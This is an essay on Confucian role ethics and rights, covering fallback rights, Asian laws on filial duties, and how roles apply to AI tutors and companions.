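Suppose a husband hits his wife two or three times a year, always apologises, and controls the family's money. He says the marriage is good, and his parents agree. If the wife may use her rights only once the marriage has broken down, she must first win the argument that it has, against everyone else in the house. She may be unsure herself, since people have told her all her life that a good wife is patient.

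The best reply is to make the wife's right depend on what her husband did, not on the state of the marriage. If he hit her, she may go to the police, even if he says the marriage is happy. This departs a little from Chan's wording but fits Chan's reason for having rights, which is to protect the basic interests of vulnerable people.

Tiwald suggests another possibility, that Confucians could encourage people to defend the rights of their friends and relatives before their own. The wife's sister could then make the complaint, and nobody could call her selfish. This would help a victim who was too frightened or ashamed to speak. But it can't replace the wife's own right, because her sister may live far away or take the husband's side.

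Neither reply removes the stigma of using rights as a fallback. If everyone believes that people use their rights only after a relationship has failed, a husband who hits his wife can accuse her of destroying the family by calling the police. Confucians who accept Chan's view would have to teach children that his violence damaged the family and that her call was a response to it.

Others worry that people will use their rights too readily. In *Rights Talk*, the legal scholar Mary Ann Glendon complained that Americans turn too many disputes into conflicts of rights, which makes discussion harder and weakens their sense of duty to the community. Chan shares this concern. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein replies that people may assert their rights more because others neglect their responsibilities.

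Within the same family, appealing to rights may both damage a relationship and be a response to damage already done. If a daughter says "you have no right" every time her mother asks about school, her mother will probably stop asking. But if the mother has opened every one of her daughter's letters for years, she has done more than any book about rights to teach her daughter to talk this way. A country doesn't have to make legal help equally easy to get for every family dispute. It can make it easy to get help against violence without encouraging people to sue over letters.

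### Rights in everyday use

David Wong gives the right to speak more work than a fallback has. As Shun and Wong explain, he distinguishes two ways to justify a right. A right based on autonomy limits how far a community may sacrifice one person's interests for the public good. A right based on community exists because it promotes that good. Wong finds the beginnings of the second kind of justification in Confucian texts that require officials to speak up:

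1. People who care about the common good still disagree about what it is.
2. A community that silences some of them is more likely to make mistakes and to change by violence.
3. People can disagree openly only if the community protects them when they do.
4. So a community has reason, for its own sake, to give its members a right to speak.

On this argument, people can use the right while their relationships are still intact. An engineer who tells a governor that his new dam will leak may be on excellent terms with him and want to stay that way. If she could use the right only after their relationship had failed, her warning might come too late.

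Someone could object that Wong's argument protects only useful speech. His best reply is that nobody knows in advance which critic will be right, so a community that wants to hear from the engineer must also put up with cranks. But the argument gives much less protection to a man who prays alone to an unpopular god and has nothing to tell the public, so he needs a right based on his own interests. Wong adds that rights also depend on communities, because someone has to raise people who can use them.

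Angle gives rights a permanent place even among good people, whereas Chan thinks they become important only when people behave badly. *Sagehood* (2009) describes law and rights as a second resort, which is milder than Chan's and Ames's last resort. Tiwald also reads Angle as giving rights some value apart from the failures they repair. In later work, Angle builds on the twentieth-century Confucian philosopher Mou Zongsan, who thought that virtue has to restrict itself. Even a very good ruler sees things from one person's position and can make mistakes. A really good ruler knows this and accepts a constitution and laws that he can't set aside when he feels sure he is right. Angle's ruler therefore wants his subjects to have rights for the same reason that he wants to be virtuous.

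A 2024 consequentialist response to Chan from Hong Kong Baptist University avoids the question of how rights fit with virtue. It treats human rights as tools of international law and justifies them by what they achieve in East Asia, instead of starting from moral rights that everyone has by nature. Confucians could then sign a treaty against torture without first deciding whether people are rights-bearing individuals. But because this justification depends on results, it seems to allow torturing one innocent man if that would prevent a war. Mencius's sages, who would not kill one innocent person to gain an empire, would refuse. A consequentialist can reply that an absolute ban has better results because officials who may make exceptions will make far too many, which is a good reason for the ban but not the sages' reason.

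### Unpaid overtime at a bakery

Ling works nights at a bakery with thirty employees. The owner, Mr Goh, gives a dinner every New Year, goes to his workers' weddings and funerals, and knows their children's names. He now owes Ling three months of overtime pay. The philosophers would probably advise the bakery as follows:

| | While Mr Goh pays on time | After three months without overtime pay |
|---|---|---|
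| Ames | Relies on shared meals, courtesy and custom | A senior baker reminds him tactfully, and a legal claim comes last |
| Ihara | Expects everyone to do their jobs | He has failed in his duty, and Ling needs a right only if the bakery no longer works as a community |
| Chan | Gives Ling a legal claim that she needn't mention | She talks to him, then goes to court if he still doesn't pay |
| Wong | Lets workers criticise the bakery without risking their jobs | They use the same freedom to raise the unpaid wages |
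| Angle | Has written rules that Mr Goh accepts for himself too | Ling makes a formal complaint, and neither of them treats it as an insult |

If Mr Goh has forgotten, Ames's tactful reminder is the best response, and a lawyer's letter would be a mistake. If he has spent the money on a new van, the reminder gives him another chance to promise to pay next month.

A complaints box wouldn't solve this problem. In an example from Tiwald, a headteacher treats pupils' complaints about homework only as information and decides for himself what to do about them. Mr Goh could treat Ling's complaint the same way and move her to the day shift because she seems tired. If she has a right to her wages, her own judgment that he owes her the money counts for something, and she can take her claim to someone else.

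Kim (2015), in *Confucian Ethics and Labor Rights*, argues that Confucians have their own reasons to want such rights. If managers were sages, he argues, they would see that social rituals alone often fail to create close communities in modern workplaces, so they would balance rituals with rights. At the bakery, the night shift may be asleep during the New Year dinner, and temporary workers may leave before anyone learns their names. Kim values these rights for their effects and accepts them as long as they are consistent with the Confucian ideal, so his position is fairly close to Chan's.

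His argument gives a good manager a reason to welcome labour rights. It helps Ling less, because a sage would already have paid her. She needs the state to give her the right whether or not Mr Goh sees its value.

Chan's list of human rights is surprisingly short for this purpose. According to Li, it includes freedom from torture and arbitrary arrest, equality before the law, a fair trial, and freedom of assembly and association, but no social or economic rights. Ling could sue under her contract and join a union, but if the contract paid too little to live on, she would have no human right to more. Rosemont, who wanted to start with social and economic rights, would have thought Chan had the priorities backwards.

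Chan keeps the list short partly to avoid encouraging the habit that Glendon described. He also thinks that courts protect civil and political rights more easily, and he points out that Confucians already have plenty of reasons to look after the poor. In his view, rulers have had too much power in the Confucian tradition, and civil and political rights help to prevent the corruption and despotism behind much severe poverty.

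Li replies that Confucians must at least add a right to education, because people without education can't use their other rights properly. This is a strong objection to Chan in particular, since rights are no use as a fallback to a worker who can't read her contract. Li also cites the Supreme Court of Minnesota, which ruled in 1993 that the state's constitution makes education a fundamental right. But the court also upheld the school funding system that poorer districts had challenged, which supports Chan's view that courts are better at declaring such rights than at funding them.

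The size of the firm may matter more than any of these lists. In HKU Bulletin, Chan gives two reasons why citizens need firmer rights against the state than relatives need against each other: officials and citizens don't know each other well, and officials have much more power. Both reasons apply to a company with twenty thousand employees. Alasdair MacIntyre, who wrote the closing essay in Shun and Wong's collection, thinks Confucians in modern states may have to live double lives for this reason, using a distinctively Confucian idea of rights in their own communities and a Western one to keep governments and corporations out of their affairs.

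If Mr Goh sold his bakery to a large chain, Ling could still settle a quarrel about the rota with the other night bakers over breakfast. But the person who decided whether to pay her overtime would work in another city and would never have met her, so she couldn't start by asking someone he respected to remind him gently. She might need to know her legal rights from her first day.

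## Family roles written into law

Ling's claim to her wages comes from a job she agreed to take. Several Asian governments also enforce duties that nobody agreed to, between parents and adult children. To do this, they have had to decide exactly what a son or daughter owes and who may demand it.

### Taking a child to a tribunal

Singapore's parliament passed the Maintenance of Parents Act in November 1995. Under the current version (*Maintenance of Parents Act 1995*, Singapore Statutes Online), a resident aged 60 or over who can't pay for basic needs may ask a special tribunal to order their adult children to pay an allowance. The tribunal may order this only if it finds it "just and equitable" and the child can afford it after providing for their own household. It may reduce or refuse the allowance if the child proves that the parent abandoned, abused or neglected them.

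The law professor Walter Woon drafted the bill because he worried about how a new sales tax would affect retired people. Wing-Cheong Chan (2004), in *The Duty to Support an Aged Parent in Singapore*, quotes him telling parliament that the bill had "nothing to do with filial piety at all". Woon said that a law could not make children love their parents but could provide a safety net when filial piety failed. Joseph Chan gives much the same reason for fallback rights.

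Other supporters sounded more Confucian. A government committee had recommended a similar law in 1984 to counter Western influence on young people, whom it considered too individualistic. In *Speech by Mr Eric Chua* (2023), a junior minister defended amendments to the Act by contrasting Singapore with societies that "regard the individual as supreme".

Opponents doubted that parents would use the law. In a 1994 newspaper survey, only 9 per cent of parents aged 50 or over with adult children said they would take a child to court for support. Yet parents made 152 applications in the last six months of 1996. NYSEAN's *Legislation And Leadership* describes bitter opposition to the bill, particularly among ethnic Chinese, who might have been expected to welcome it.

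Most of these disputes end in a settlement. In the tribunal's first financial year, mediation settled 131 of 189 applications. Since 2011, the law has put more weight on conciliation by an official, the Commissioner for the Maintenance of Parents, before anyone applies to the tribunal. Applications to the tribunal fell from 199 in 2009 to 55 in 2014, according to IPS Commons' *Managing the Challenges of an Ageing Society*. *Data On The Number Of Cases Lodged With The Commissioner For The Maintenance Of Parents*, from Singapore's Ministry of Social and Family Development, reports that of 317 cases between January 2019 and September 2021, the Commissioner's office resolved 289, or 91 per cent, and sent the other 28 to the tribunal. The tribunal's mediators get the disputes that conciliation could not resolve, and they settled 51 per cent in 2017, according to the ministry's *Maintenance applications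 submitted to the Tribunal for the Maintenance of Parents*.

A child can settle with a parent without reconciling. Woon had hoped that fear of a public hearing would lead children to agree to pay, and the tribunal's hearings, though private, may have a similar effect. REACH's *Public Consultation on the Amendments to the Maintenance of Parents Act* reports that about a quarter of the Commissioner's cases, and a third of the tribunal's, involved people who alleged that their parents had abused, neglected or abandoned them. Some of these people may have paid mainly to avoid facing the parent at a hearing.

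The small number of claims, which Chua put at just over 100 in 2022, is also hard to interpret. It may be that most Singaporean children are looking after their parents, but some neglected parents are too ashamed to complain. Yeo (2023), in *Speech at the Second Reading of the Maintenance of Parents (Amendment) Bill*, told parliament about a widow in her eighties who came home to find that her son had changed the locks and put her belongings outside. She and her late husband had sold their own home to buy this one for him. Yeo's legal clinic advised her to seek an order against him, but she could not bear to put him through a tribunal.

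### Who owns the duty

The widow has something very like a claim-right against her son, but the 2023 amendments, which took effect in July 2024, weakened her power to choose not to enforce it. Chua complained that some parents in state-funded welfare homes refused to claim from children who could afford to pay. The Commissioner may now pursue such children even if the parent has not started a claim.

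When he does so, the son's duty looks more like a driver's duty to keep away from a fire hydrant than a neighbour's duty to return an ox. The parent can't excuse the son, and the state has an interest in the result because it has been paying for her bed. Chua denied that the government wanted to shift its costs onto children and said that few cases would qualify.

The defence of abuse also departs from the classical idea of a son, exemplified by Shun, who went on serving parents who had tried to kill him. In a 2019 survey that Chua cites, 96 per cent of Singaporeans aged 15 to 64 agreed that they had a duty to care for their parents regardless of their faults. The tribunal is less demanding, and in 1996 it refused to make five sons pay their 79-year-old father 700 dollars a month. He had lived apart from the family since 1963, and the sons produced nine police reports of threats and assaults.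 Since July 2024, a parent with a record of abuse has needed permission to apply.

Wing-Cheong Chan explains the Act by reciprocity, with children repaying the care they received. Sons-in-law owe their wives' parents nothing because those parents did not raise them. He would go further and make the duty depend on who actually raised the child, which would extend it to boys whom Chinese and Hindu families adopt by custom without legal papers. On his account, the duty comes from gratitude rather than from the role.

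Role ethicists have a further reason to be uneasy about the Act. Rosemont expected people who think in terms of roles to secure social and economic rights more easily than individualists do. In Singapore, politicians have instead cited children's duties as a reason to limit what the state provides. Woon warned that if the state supported the old, every taxpayer would have to pay. The Act does nothing for a widow who has no children, or whose only son is as poor as she is. Government schemes help some people in these situations, but the Act gives the best protection to parents with prosperous children.

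### Orders to visit

China's legislature amended its law on the rights of the elderly in December 2012, and the changes took effect on 1 July 2013. International Business Times' *China Enacts Law Requiring Adult Children To Visit Their Elderly Parents* quotes the most famous clause, which requires family members who live apart from their parents to "often visit or send regards". The law also requires employers to respect workers' entitlement to home leave.

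NDTV (2013) attributes the change to frequent reports of neglected parents while market reforms were breaking up extended families. Xiao Jinming, a law professor who helped draft the law, said its main purpose was to raise awareness. In China Digital Times, he speaks of "the right of elderly people to ask for emotional support". So this law, too, turns a child's duty into a claim that a parent has to sue to enforce.

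In the first ruling under the new wording, a court in the eastern city of Wuxi told a couple to visit the wife's 77-year-old mother or risk fines and detention. Logos Press' *In China, Parents Can Sue Adult Children for Neglecting Them* says they had to visit at least once every two months and on holidays. According to NDTV, most courts are gentler and usually get the children to agree to visit more often, typically with no money involved. The Los Angeles Times' *China's 'visit your parents' law weighs on many in one-child nation* mentions suits in Sichuan, Henan and Jiangsu provinces. These reports show that some parents have used the law, but not how many, or whether their children kept visiting.

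The legal duty to visit parents "often" can be criticized as vague, since it might mean every Sunday or every New Year. Some younger Chinese also suspected that the government wanted families to bear more of the cost of an ageing population. Their suspicion is understandable, because a married couple who are both only children may have four parents to visit, perhaps in two distant cities.

A deeper difficulty is that *xiao* requires respect as well as material support. Singapore's Act enforces little more than the support, while China's clause is meant to enforce some of the respect too. A judge can find out whether a daughter visited for the Mid-Autumn Festival, but can't make her enjoy the meal or ask how her mother has been sleeping. The visit may still do some good, because a lonely mother may prefer a reluctant visit to none, and the daughter may become less reluctant over time.

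The same law also protects old people from their children. Their entitlements, according to the South China Morning Post, include the freedom to marry without their children's interference. A widower could therefore sue his son for failing to visit, and rely on the same law if the son tried to stop him from remarrying. The law protects his freedom to remarry even if the son sincerely believes that it would dishonour his dead mother.

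### Relatives as witnesses

Chinese law also sometimes excuses people from a public duty because of their family roles. In March 2012, the National People's Congress revised the Criminal Procedure Law to let courts force unwilling witnesses to appear at trial, unless they are the defendant's spouse, parents or children. Legislators explained that making close relatives accuse a defendant in court would damage the family. Guo Qiyong, one of Liu Qingping's opponents in the debate about the stolen sheep, had argued that Chinese law should let relatives keep silent.

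The exemption allows much less than Confucius did when he said that fathers and sons cover up for each other. Police may still question a son, and a court may use his written statement. Chinese criminal courts have long relied on such statements and seldom hear witnesses in person, so the exemption probably makes little difference to most families.

In August 2013, the exemption, meant to protect families, worked against a defendant. The politician Bo Xilai, on trial for corruption, wanted to question his wife, Gu Kailai, whose statements prosecutors were using against him. She refused to appear, and the court said it couldn't compel her, so Bo couldn't challenge her evidence by questioning her.

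This happened because the exemption belongs to the witness. Unlike the laws on support and visits, it gives a parent no claim against a child. A thief's son may stay away from the trial or come and testify, and his father can't require him to do either. A role ethicist would approve of letting the son decide, since he has to judge what loyalty requires. But the exemption leaves the defendant worse off unless he also has a right to exclude statements he can't challenge.

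### A role that a court rejected

Under South Korea's *hoju* system, every family on the official register had a legal head, normally a man. A woman moved to her husband's register when she married, and their children joined it. When the head died, his son succeeded him ahead of his widow, so a toddler could become the legal head of his mother and grandmother. A child brought up by a divorced mother usually stayed on the father's register.

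Defenders considered *hoju* part of Korea's Confucian heritage, though its modern legal form owed much to Japanese colonial rule. They could also point out that earlier reforms had removed most of the family head's practical powers. Women's groups replied that the register still publicly marked families as belonging to their men.

In February 2005, the Constitutional Court ruled by six votes to three that the main provisions conflicted with the constitution. One article of the constitution tells the state to sustain and develop traditional culture, and another bases marriage and family life on individual dignity and equality between the sexes. The majority's argument on tradition can be put like this:

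1. The constitution protects a tradition only in a form that fits present-day life and the constitution's other values.
2. Equality of the sexes and individual dignity in family life are among those values.
3. *Hoju* ranked family members by sex and assigned them to families whatever they wanted.
4. So the duty to preserve tradition can't justify *hoju*.

The majority added that respect for ancestors, care for parents and family harmony could continue as matters of culture and ethics without a male head. The dissenting judges defended *hoju* as a reasonable continuation of the custom of tracing families through the father. Parliament changed the law the following month, and the system ended on 1 January 2008.

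The argument depends mostly on the first premise, and a traditionalist could object that this premise protects only traditions that modern judges already like. But Korean tradition, like any long tradition, contained conflicting elements, and the judges needed some way to choose among them. Like Rosenlee's revision of women's roles, their ruling kept *xiao* and dropped the ranking of men above women.

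Rectifying names would have supported only part of this result. A register that lists a three-year-old as head of the family plainly uses the wrong name, because his mother earns the money and makes the decisions. But the name fits a capable son of forty who takes charge of the family when his father dies. The judges needed the constitutional guarantee of equality to rule out his headship too.

The court has not removed every legal privilege of rank in the family. South Korean law bars people from filing criminal complaints against their own parents or grandparents, except for offences such as domestic and sexual violence. In 2011, five of the nine judges voted to strike down the ban, but the constitution requires six.

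### Confucian reasons for everyone

South Koreans who want to keep or change such laws need reasons they can offer one another. More than half of South Koreans have no religion, and many others are Christians or Buddhists. Far fewer than 1 per cent named Confucianism as their religion in the 2015 census, though many more bow at their grandparents' graves.

The political theorist Sungmoon Kim (2015), in *Public Reason Confucianism*, asks how a state could promote Confucian values without treating the other citizens unfairly. He borrows the idea of a public reason from John Rawls, who meant a reason that citizens can share despite their different religions and philosophies. Kim's argument runs roughly as follows:

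1. A democracy should justify its laws with reasons that citizens of different beliefs can share.
2. People of many religions in East Asia share civic habits with Confucian roots, such as respect for parents and elders.
3. They can share these habits without accepting a complete Confucian philosophy.
4. So reasons based on these habits can be public reasons.
5. So the state may promote Confucian values of this kind, provided that citizens remain free to hold other beliefs.

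Rawls would have objected to the last step, because he thought governments should not rely on any particular view of the good life when settling basic questions of justice. Kim thinks a Confucian state can't be neutral in this way and doesn't need to be.

Woon's case for the Singapore Act comes close to passing Kim's test. A Muslim, a Christian and an atheist can all accept that someone whose parents fed him for twenty years should not let them go hungry. The Galen Centre defends a Malaysian bill, based partly on Singapore's Act, by telling Chinese families that it reflects the *xiao* they already profess and by appealing to Hindus through their own tradition. These appeals may persuade both groups, but they give each a separate reason, whereas Kim wants reasons that the groups can discuss together.

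Baldwin Wong objects in *A non-sectarian comprehensive Confucianism?* that there is no clear line between shared Confucian habits and the full philosophy, so sectarian laws could gain legitimacy they don't deserve. For example, many Korean families under *hoju*, including some that had never read Mencius, expected the eldest son to lead the rites for their ancestors. A politician could have called male headship a shared civic habit and used this as a public reason to keep *hoju*. The women it ranked below their sons also took part in the rites, but that doesn't mean they agreed to the ranking.

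In his later work, as Harvard University's *Confucian Democratic Constitutionalism* summarises it, Kim answers that courts should guard a society's core values and also protect the rights of individuals and minorities, while the people keep a right to reconsider what those rights mean. This would stop *hoju*, but mainly through equal rights. Kim believes that the content of those rights is closely tied to Confucian values. That is plausible for Mencius's belief that anyone can become a sage, but much less so for the old rules of succession.

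### Zhang and Rosemont on the family

Even people who share Rosemont's theory disagree about what particular roles require. The Chinese philosopher Zhang Xianglong (2016), in *Book Reviews*, praised *Against Individualism* and found its criticisms of the individual convincing. But he was "a little bit uneasy" that Rosemont accepted same-sex families unconditionally. He was also surprised that Rosemont would let a couple in their early thirties send an aged parent to a nursing home when their children, home and jobs "take up 120 percent of our time".

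Zhang bases his first objection on *yin* and *yang*, the opposed but mutually dependent sides that Chinese thinkers found throughout nature. He quotes a commentary in the *Book of Changes*, an old divination text that became a Confucian classic. There, heaven and earth give rise to all things, which give rise to men and women, then to husbands and wives, and then to parents and children. Zhang concludes that the difference between the sexes limits what can be a family.

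The passage supports the claim that every child has a mother and a father, but it doesn't follow that the child must be raised by them, or by a man and a woman at all. Zhang also finds *yin* and *yang* in the relation between parents and children. A father and son are both male, so two people of the same sex can evidently have that relation. If so, Zhang needs another reason why two husbands can't have it.

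Zhang's objection about nursing homes is stronger. He argues that Rosemont overlooked the economic causes of individualism, since modern work creates the lack of time that is supposed to excuse Rosemont's couple. He says farming and crafts made it easier to look after parents and children. The couple could reply that they have to live in the existing economy, and that a parent with advanced dementia may be safer with trained nurses. Their excuse would be weaker if machines did most paid work, though machines might then do the nursing too. Zhang doesn't consider the parent's own wishes, and some parents would rather live among people their own age than with a son.

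Their shared theory can't settle either dispute, because each man can claim to be describing how to live the role well. Zhang can appeal to the classics, but Rosemont was openly willing to revise them. The people in the roles know most about their own families, but a son and his mother may disagree just as sharply.

Governments can settle the legal part of such disputes, though not always smoothly. In Taiwan, the Constitutional Court ruled in May 2017 that the law had to let same-sex couples marry. In a November 2018 referendum, about 72 per cent of voters voted to restrict marriage in the Civil Code to a man and a woman. The legislature then passed a separate marriage law for same-sex couples, which took effect in May 2019. Kim recommends roughly this division of authority, in which courts protect a minority while citizens and legislators argue about the form the law should take. Zhang could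 still believe that the couples had misunderstood marriage, but he would have no power to stop them from marrying.

Giving a majority the last word on how a good son behaves would be harder to justify. In 1997, Singapore's tribunal ruled on a 76-year-old woman whose four children found her difficult to live with. It said they had to put up with the problems of her old age, and ordered them to take turns housing her for a month each, as they had once agreed to do. The tribunal could decide where she lived each month, but she and her children still had to work out how to live together.

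## Artificial systems in human roles

A tribunal can decide which of her children an elderly woman lives with, but it can't make them good companions. Companies now sell AI systems that can talk to her all evening. Other systems teach algebra or counsel unhappy people. Their makers and users call them companions, tutors and carers, and whether these names fit depends on what holding a role involves.

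Every role has a function, the good it is supposed to do. A tutor helps her pupil understand fractions, and a carer keeps an old man clean, fed and safe. A role usually also involves a relationship, in which each side matters to the other and both change over time. Confucius relied on a similar distinction in *Analects* 2.7, when he complained that people thought it was enough to feed their parents.

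Suppose a widow in Wuxi has a son in Shenzhen who rarely calls her. He pays for a service that imitates his voice and phones her every evening to ask how she slept. The calls may do her good, and they do part of what a son does. But if she discovered the arrangement, she would not agree that her son had been in touch, and a court applying China's law on visiting parents would probably side with her.

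### What relationships are for

*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) begins with a user who tells a chatbot that she is lonely and depressed and has nobody to talk to. The chatbot replies that it can't discuss her personal life and that she should look for help elsewhere. This reply would be a serious fault in an app that screens people for mental illness, but it might be a sensible limit in a maths tutor.

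To explain such differences, they describe four functions that relationships between two people can serve:

- Care: people give help because the other person needs it, without expecting a particular benefit in return.
- Transaction: people exchange benefits and keep track of them, so that each gets a fair return.
- Hierarchy: people with unequal authority coordinate what they do, to the advantage of both.
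- Mating: people find and keep sexual partners, and may raise children with them.

Each kind of relationship calls for some of these functions and discourages or forbids others. A parent owes a small child care and has authority over her, and nearly every society forbids sex between them. Close friends also care for each other, but they usually avoid keeping track of who owes whom. People therefore judge the same conduct differently in different relationships. They condemn a father who doesn't feed his hungry daughter much more harshly than a restaurant owner who doesn't feed a hungry man who has no money. In American samples, these expectations predicted people's moral judgments better than genetic relatedness or social closeness did.

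The expectations also vary with place and time. Neighbours in a Chinese farming village may help one another without keeping track of favours, while neighbours in a city block of flats may expect something in return. Doctors used to make decisions for their patients, but now doctors and patients more often make them together.

Role ethicists will find much of this familiar, but Earp and colleagues say that their model only describes the norms people hold and doesn't show whether those norms are good. When they recommend something, they argue from benefits and harms that they expect most readers to recognise. Angle's objection about Stan, the bully who thinks he is a good father, doesn't apply to them because they never claim that roles justify the norms attached to them.

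### Care from a machine

Earp and colleagues assume that present AI systems and their near successors have no experiences. On this assumption, a companion system has no welfare that its user could look after in return. It also lacks the limits that give human attention some of its value. A friend who listens for an evening gives up something else she could have done, whereas the system can talk to thousands of people at once.

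Using machines as counsellors can have advantages. After a war or a terrorist attack, far more people may need counselling than there are human counsellors. Someone ashamed of his drinking may also find it easier to tell a machine.

Some writers distinguish caring about someone from behaving caringly. A nurse who washes a patient as part of her job behaves caringly whether or not she has any special concern for him. An AI system can supply some of this behaviour. A machine nurse therefore seems closer to a human nurse than a machine friend does to a human friend, since nurses are paid for their work and friends are rarely paid to listen.

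A commercial system also involves a third party, the company that provides it. Earp and colleagues compare this with parents who hire a nanny to look after their child. If the parents can no longer afford her, they will try to prepare the child for her departure, and she may worry about the child too. A company has no such concern for a lonely customer unless it is good for business. When the makers of Replika, a companion app, updated it so that it stopped responding to sexual advances, some users said the change had done them real harm. A human partner may change just as suddenly, but the user can ask her why.

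A company that sells companionship also has to decide how often to remind users that the system doesn't care about them. Frequent reminders may upset users who had begun to see it as a friend. Without reminders, users may trust the system too much and tell it things they would otherwise keep private. Earp and colleagues want companies to keep making a system's role and limits clear. This is easy for a tutor, since a pupil who knows it is a machine learns fractions just as well, but for a companion the reminder may spoil the companionship the customer is paying for.

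Machine care can also affect relationships between people. Early evidence suggests that people who get instant help from AI agents begin to expect it from human agents too. The philosopher Shannon Vallor has argued that people who leave caring to robots may lose chances to develop empathy and other virtues. This should especially concern Confucians, because they think people learn humaneness largely by looking after their own families. If a robot gives a man's father his dinner every evening, the father may eat as well as before, but the son doesn't learn patience by caring for him.

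### Ten equations by tomorrow

Maya is fourteen and has ten equations to solve for tomorrow. At ten in the evening, she asks her AI tutor for the answers.

Developers commonly train such systems by asking people to compare pairs of answers, then adjusting the system to produce more of the kind they chose. This method is usually described as aligning the system with human preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues instead that the people comparing answers are mostly applying standards, such as harmlessness, rather than saying what they would like for themselves as users, and that a machine can learn roughly what those standards are from their choices.

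The paper therefore proposes that developers aim at the standards directly. A system with a narrow task should follow the norms for that task. A general-purpose assistant should follow "the normative ideal of an assistant", instead of one user's preferences or the whole of human morality. For Maya, the choice of target could make a considerable difference:

| What the system follows | What Maya probably gets |
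|---|---|
| Her request | Ten answers |
| What she would want after thinking it over | Hints if she wants to pass the exam, answers if she plans to give up maths |
| The ideal of an assistant | Ten answers, with an offer to explain them |
| The ideal of a tutor | A hint for the first equation, then a chance to try the second alone |

Many pupils really want to learn, so a system that respected their deeper preferences would give them hints. A defender of preferences may say the same of Maya. But if she has thought about it and doesn't care about maths, her preferences no longer give the system a reason to withhold the answers, though the role of tutor still does, as it would for Nora, the new teacher whose class included a boy who couldn't read.

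Earp and colleagues would also ask about the relationship. A human teacher combines care with hierarchy and sometimes overrides a pupil's present wishes for her later benefit. Earp and colleagues leave open how far an AI tutor should do this. They suggest, among other things, that users who are competent to decide could authorise it in advance, as Ulysses did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast. Maya could agree on Sunday that the tutor will not give her answers during the week, though at fourteen she may need her parents to agree as well.

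The two approaches complement each other here. The ideal of a good tutor, who tries to make herself unnecessary, gives a standard for Maya's lesson. Earp and colleagues' attention to the provider explains why a company might depart from that standard. If the company earns more the longer Maya stays online, it has a financial reason to keep her coming back every night.

But a system aligned with a role is only as good as the accepted idea of that role. A system that followed the ideal of a secretary held by many managers in 1955 would have lied to the boss's wife about where he was. If most parents think a good tutor drills children for exams, a system built to their ideal will drill Maya. Rectifying names had the same weakness. The pupils, parents and teachers affected by an AI tutor need some way to dispute what its makers mean by "tutor".

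### Giving orders and refusing them

Earp and colleagues consider the view that authority requires moral responsibility, which AI systems arguably lack. On this view, Maya doesn't have to obey the tutor when it tells her to put her phone away. The tutor is like a small girl who orders her older brothers about. They may play along, but her orders don't oblige them to do anything. Earp and colleagues expect that pupils might still come to feel obliged by an AI teacher that explains things well and detects when they are confused.

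That feeling could be partly correct even if the system has no authority of its own. A school timetable isn't responsible for anything, yet a pupil who ignores it disobeys the people who drew it up. The tutor's instructions could bind Maya in the same way if her school had approved them, and she could then take any complaint to the school.

A good subordinate sometimes has to refuse an order. Armies, for example, expect soldiers to reject an order to harm innocent civilians. Developers can build refusals into AI systems, and Earp and colleagues think they should. At present, however, these limits typically constrain users but not designers, who can change them.

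When a system declines a user's request because its maker has forbidden it, but can't object to anything its maker decides, its refusal looks rather like the Confucian duty of remonstrance without the most important part. Yan Ying objected to the duke himself, while this system is like a minister who corrects everyone at court except the duke. It may still prevent a lot of harm, but someone else has to correct the maker.

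### Playing a role and living it

Most role ethicists would probably deny that an AI tutor has a relationship with Maya. In a note on Confucianism, Earp and colleagues explain that Confucians consider felt emotion (*qing*, 情) and human connection (*ren*) essential, and that systems lacking them could disturb the relationships on which harmony depends.

This answer is harder for Rosemont to defend than it first appears. Suppose one system has taught Maya for six years. It has a record of every mistake she has made, it teaches her differently from any other pupil, and her parents call it her tutor. The system and Maya have a lasting relation in which both have changed. If a person consists only of such relations, as Rosemont thought, it is unclear what the system lacks.

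Rosemont would say that an artificial tutor plays its role and does not live it. But like Rosemont himself, the system isn't somebody else after the lesson, as an actor is after playing Hamlet.

A better explanation is that nothing matters to the system. If Maya fails her exam, Nora may lie awake wondering what she did wrong, and then apologise or teach the next class differently. Engineers can adjust the system so that fewer pupils fail, but assuming it has no experiences, it can't mind that Maya failed. This explanation seems right to me, and it requires a subject who experiences the relationship, in addition to the relationship itself. Bockover argued that human beings are such subjects. Ames might instead say that the system lacks a living body and a place in a family, but these are also more than a list of roles.

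So the AI tutor gives role ethicists another reason to accept the weaker account of persons, on which a continuing, self-aware human being lives his or her roles. On that account, they can say that the system performs much of a tutor's function but isn't a party to the relationship. They would have to reconsider if someone built a system that did have experiences.

### A good machine and a good life

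In *Uma diferença fundamental entre seres humanos virtuosos e sistemas de IA robótica*, Chenyang Li (2026) tries to distinguish people from machines without settling whether machines can be conscious. The Macau newspaper *Hoje Macau* serialised the essay in Portuguese in September 2026.

Li starts from Aristotle's idea that a thing's virtue is whatever makes it perform its function well. By this standard, a robot vacuum cleaner with strong suction that cleans thoroughly is a virtuous vacuum cleaner. Paro, a Japanese therapeutic robot for people with dementia and similar conditions, has been used in about 30 countries, and Li credits it with patience, gentleness and reliability. Some philosophers would object that a robot can't have virtues because it has no moral agency or emotions. Li calls this objection circular because its definition of virtue already requires them.

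The charge is fair against someone who offers only the definition, but an opponent can also give a reason for the definition. We admire a nurse's patience partly because she feels irritation and doesn't show it, while Paro has no irritation to control. Li can keep the word "virtue" for both as long as he doesn't suggest they deserve the same admiration.

His main distinction is between specific virtues and a comprehensive one. Confucius's disciple Zilu was brave, and Yan Hui loved learning, but for Confucius the aim of a human life was *ren*, which Li treats as a virtue of the whole person. He cites *Analects* 2.12, where Confucius says that the cultivated person is not a vessel, meaning a tool with one use. Aristotle similarly thought that playing the flute well didn't make someone a good human being. In steps, Li's argument is:

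1. A thing's virtues depend on its purposes.
2. Designers give AI robots specific purposes.
3. So AI robots have specific virtues.
4. Human beings also have the purpose of living a good human life, whatever roles they hold.
5. A good human life requires the comprehensive virtue of *ren*.
6. So people can aim at a kind of virtue that AI robots don't have.

Li considers a simpler contrast between people, who have to become virtuous, and robots, which are made virtuous. He finds this contrast less clear than it looks, because a robot vacuum cleaner can map a new flat and get better at cleaning it.

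The second premise fits a vacuum cleaner better than a general-purpose assistant, which may help Maya with algebra in the afternoon and comfort her grandfather at night. Li can reply that Aristotle thought a good life was more than a collection of specific virtues, since someone also needs to judge when Zilu's courage has become recklessness. But an assistant can already weigh one aim against another, for example when a helpful answer might also be dangerous. If the comprehensive virtue adds only this kind of judgment, the difference is a matter of degree.

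I think Li needs to say that a woman has a life that can go well or badly for her, and that *ren* is excellence in leading it, whereas nothing goes well or badly for the assistant, however many jobs it does. This would restore a sharp difference between them, but it would also bring back the question about consciousness that he had hoped to avoid.

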